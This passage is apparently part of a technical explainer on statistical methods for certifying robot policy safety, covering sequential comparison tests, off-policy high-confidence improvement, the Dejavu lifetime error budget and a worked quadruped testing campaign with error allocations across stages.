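In hardware results collected before STEP was applied, a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials early in its training and 92% later on. STEP would have detected the difference after 19 trials of each version with a planned maximum of 50, and after 23 with a maximum of 500. With a difference this large, planning for a much longer test added only four trials of each version.

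Small differences take far more trials to detect. Two policies that put a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and no method reached a decision. If those were the true rates, a confident decision would require planning for about 500 trials per policy.

The comparison closest to safety testing is a simulated block-stacking task, because the two policies had success rates of 0% and 3%. At a 1% error level, STEP needed 225 trials per policy. A betting-style method with no maximum number of trials needed 329, because it reserves part of its allowed error for trials that are never run.

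*Beyond Binary Success* extends the betting approach to partial scores. Each pair of trials multiplies the capital by 1 + ξ(new score − old score), where ξ is the bet. Over five hardware tasks, the test needed 286 trials in total for the two policies using partial scores, while STEP needed 376 using only success or failure. The paper's proof shows that if the new policy is no better, the test favors it with probability at most δ. The main theorem instead states the guarantee as the probability that the new policy is no better given that the test has favored it, which the proof does not establish.

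Safety margins might reduce the number of trials needed in the same way, but a higher average margin doesn't imply fewer violations. Comparing two policies also can't replace an acceptance test, because the better one may still exceed the limit.

### Updating a policy that already works

Many robots that need a safety test already run an older policy, and its logs can help evaluate a new policy before the new one moves the robot. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) does this with importance weights, which make a logged run count for more if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to choose the same actions.

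Testing two policies on the same data could double the error rate, and a search may consider thousands. To guard against picking a policy that did well by chance, their method uses one fifth of the logged runs to search for a candidate and the rest to test that candidate's safety once. If the candidate fails, the method returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays in use.

In Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, the version with an exact guarantee could improve the policy with 900 runs. Versions based on a t-test or the bootstrap needed fewer runs, but their approximations can let the error rate exceed δ. The exact bound is very cautious. In a separate check on artificial data, it was never wrong in 100,000 trials, although the allowed error rate was 5%.

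Thomas and colleagues also repeat the whole procedure to keep improving a policy. They state that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrects this to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ at 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it gives no guarantee for a robot that gets a new policy every month for two years.

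*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) extends the divided test to other kinds of harm. The user defines a measure of undesirable behavior, and a "Seldonian" algorithm must keep the probability of returning a solution that exceeds the limit on that measure at or below δ. The algorithm was tested on insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm returned no such policy in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with one to five months of data.

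### Dejavu: one error budget for the robot's lifetime

Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, addresses repeated policy updates. It trains candidate policies in simulation and tests each one on logs from the policy currently in use. Its guarantee covers every policy it will ever deploy.

The test works as follows:

1. Train a candidate in simulation, starting from the current policy and staying close to it, then freeze it.
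2. Take the logged runs of the current policy. At each step, divide the candidate's probability of choosing the logged action by the current policy's probability.
3. Weight the cost at each step by the product of these ratios up to that step, and add up the weighted costs.
4. Use the betting method to put an upper bound on the average, and add an allowance for costs after the recorded part of the run.
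5. Deploy the candidate as soon as the bound is at or below the cost limit. Otherwise collect more runs of the current policy, until the data budget runs out or success looks unlikely.

Suppose the current policy takes a long stride 20% of the time in some state and the candidate would take one 30% of the time. A logged long stride then gets a ratio of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. If the next action has a ratio of 0.8, a cost at that second step is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The weights are "per-decision" because each cost is weighted only by the ratios of the actions taken up to that step. Later actions couldn't have caused the cost, so including their ratios would add noise.

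The bound doesn't depend on the simulator. A bad simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass, but it can't make an unsafe candidate look safe. The amount of data needed depends on the candidate's slack, which is how far its true cost lies below the limit. If random variation between runs dominates, halving the slack roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

### How the lifetime budget works

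If every test had the same error level, the total error would eventually exceed any limit. Dejavu instead allocates a fraction 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) of the lifetime error budget to each stage k, starting from k = 0. The fractions are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 1 however long the robot stays in service.

A new stage starts only when a candidate passes. Within a stage, Dejavu holds back part of the allowance in case the first candidate fails, and later candidates can use the same logs. When a candidate passes, it hands its error level to the next test, for the same reason as in Holm's procedure. With the lifetime budget of 7.5% that Tangri and Calliess use, the rules give these levels:

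| History | Error level of the next test |
| --- | --- |
| No tests yet | 1.88% |
| One refusal | 0.94% |
| Two refusals | 0.31% |
| One deployment | 2.71% |
| Two deployments in a row | 3.18% |

Over a long run of successes, the level approaches 4.8% instead of shrinking to zero. Tangri and Calliess allow another 2.5% for the chance that the first policy was unsafe. The probability that at least one deployed policy ever exceeds the cost limit is then at most 10%.

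The guarantee has several conditions:

- The cost of each step has a known maximum.
- The product of the ratios never exceeds a set cap, about 2.7 in the experiments.
- Nobody trains or chooses a candidate using logs or test results from the current policy.
- The first policy is safe, or has passed its own test.
- Runs are independent, and the environment doesn't change.

The third condition will frustrate engineers. If they study the logs to find out why a candidate failed and use what they learn to choose the next one, they can't test the new candidate on the same logs.

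### Three simulated benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 random seeds each. They trained the candidates in one simulator and used a second, deliberately harder one in place of the real world.

| Task | A step costs 1 if the agent | How the "real" version differed | Average "real" steps used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | runs faster than 3.21 m/s | Motor gain 10–30% higher | 9.57 million |
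| PointGoal | enters a hazard | Motor gain 10–30% higher, commands one step late | 8.65 million |
| IcyLake | steps on an icy tile | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% | 0.80 million |

Dejavu kept its lifetime guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. High-confidence policy improvement was also safe, but its policies hardly improved. Constrained policy optimization, which learns directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit.

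SPiDR stayed safe without training on "real" data, but it got less reward than Dejavu. It also needed a separate penalty setting for each task, which Tangri and Calliess chose by trying several values in the "real" environment. But As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two physical robots, while Dejavu has no hardware results.

Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm a 10% lifetime guarantee. Even if no seed ever deployed an unsafe policy, the 95% upper bound on the probability of deploying one would be 14%. Support for the guarantee therefore comes mainly from the proof, which holds only if its conditions are met.

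One of those conditions failed in the experiments. The average weight after capping would be exactly 1 if the ratios never exceeded the cap, but it was 0.98 on IcyLake, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.80 on HalfCheetahVelocity. Capping can only lower the estimated cost, so this error makes candidates look safer than they are. If the missing 20% were spread evenly over a HalfCheetahVelocity run, the maximum bias under the formula would be 20 cost units, compared with a limit of 5. The true bias is probably much smaller because most steps have zero cost, but the stated guarantee doesn't strictly apply to that task.

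Dejavu bounds an expected cost that gives less weight to later steps. With its discount factor of 0.99, a walking robot's fall at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as a fall at the start, so a low bound doesn't imply a low probability of violating the constraint. The ratios also require the current policy to choose its actions partly at random, but many robots run their policies without randomness after training.

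The method also needs a lot of data. At 50 steps a second, 9.57 million steps are about 53 hours of motion, in roughly 9,600 runs. A delivery fleet could collect that many runs in normal service, but a laboratory with one quadruped couldn't. Tangri and Calliess call sample efficiency the method's main limitation. For a single robot whose policy is updated only a few times, it is more practical to test each new version directly and record how much of the allowed error probability each test uses.

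### A campaign from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to show that a quadruped violates its constraint in at most 5% of runs. The team plans to publish a separate claim for the gantry, the slack tether and free running, and it wants at most a 5% chance that any published claim is false. On the tether, a run counts as a violation if the robot falls or the line tension exceeds 20% of the robot's weight.

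Before the first run, the team assigns an error level of 1% to the gantry test, 1% to the tether test and 2% to the free-running test, and keeps 1% for a retest. A test passes only if all its runs are clean. When a test passes, its error level carries over to the next test; otherwise, that error level can't be reused.

Version 1 completes 90 clean gantry runs. Its tether test starts with the 1% set aside for it plus the 1% from the gantry test, and with the 2% total it needs 77 clean runs. In run 31, a rear foot slips, the robot sinks, and the tether tension reaches 34% of the robot's weight, which ends the test.

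The log shows that a knee motor delivered less torque than the policy commanded. The team measures the motor on the bench, corrects the simulator and trains version 2. This is a new policy, so it starts again on the gantry, and none of version 1's 121 runs count toward its tests.

| Test | New error | Handed on | Level | Clean runs needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1, gantry | 1% | 0 | 1% | 90 | Passed |
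| Version 1, tether | 1% | 1% | 2% | 77 | Violation in run 31 |
| Version 2, gantry | 1% | 0 | 1% | 90 | Passed |
| Version 2, tether | 0 | 1% | 1% | 90 | Passed |
| Version 2, free | 2% | 1% | 3% | 69 | Passed |

The "new error" column adds up to 5%, which limits the chance of a false pass anywhere in the table. The campaign took 370 runs, 249 of them with version 2. The claim that matters for use is this:

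*Version 2, frozen, in free runs drawn from the listed conditions, violates the constraint in at most 5% of runs, with 95% confidence over the whole campaign.*

The team can't justify reporting a stronger result. Clopper-Pearson gives a 95% bound of 4.2% for 69 clean runs, but that calculation allows a 5% chance of error on the last test alone, and the plan allowed that test only 3%. Pooling all 249 runs of version 2 would give a bound of 1.2%, but 180 of those runs had a line attached to the robot.

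Publishing three claims also made the tests harder to pass. A robot with a true violation probability of 0.5% at every stage would get through version 2's 249 runs without a violation only 29% of the time. If the team had needed only the free-running claim, it could have used the gantry and tether stages as 29-run gates and assigned the whole 5% to a final test of 59 runs. The same robot would then have passed 56% of the time, and the protection against a false claim about free running would have been at least as strong.

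The 3% from the last test is still available for version 3. If version 2 had failed in free running, none of the budget would have been left. The team could still have repaired the robot, but retesting it would have meant announcing a total error above 5%.
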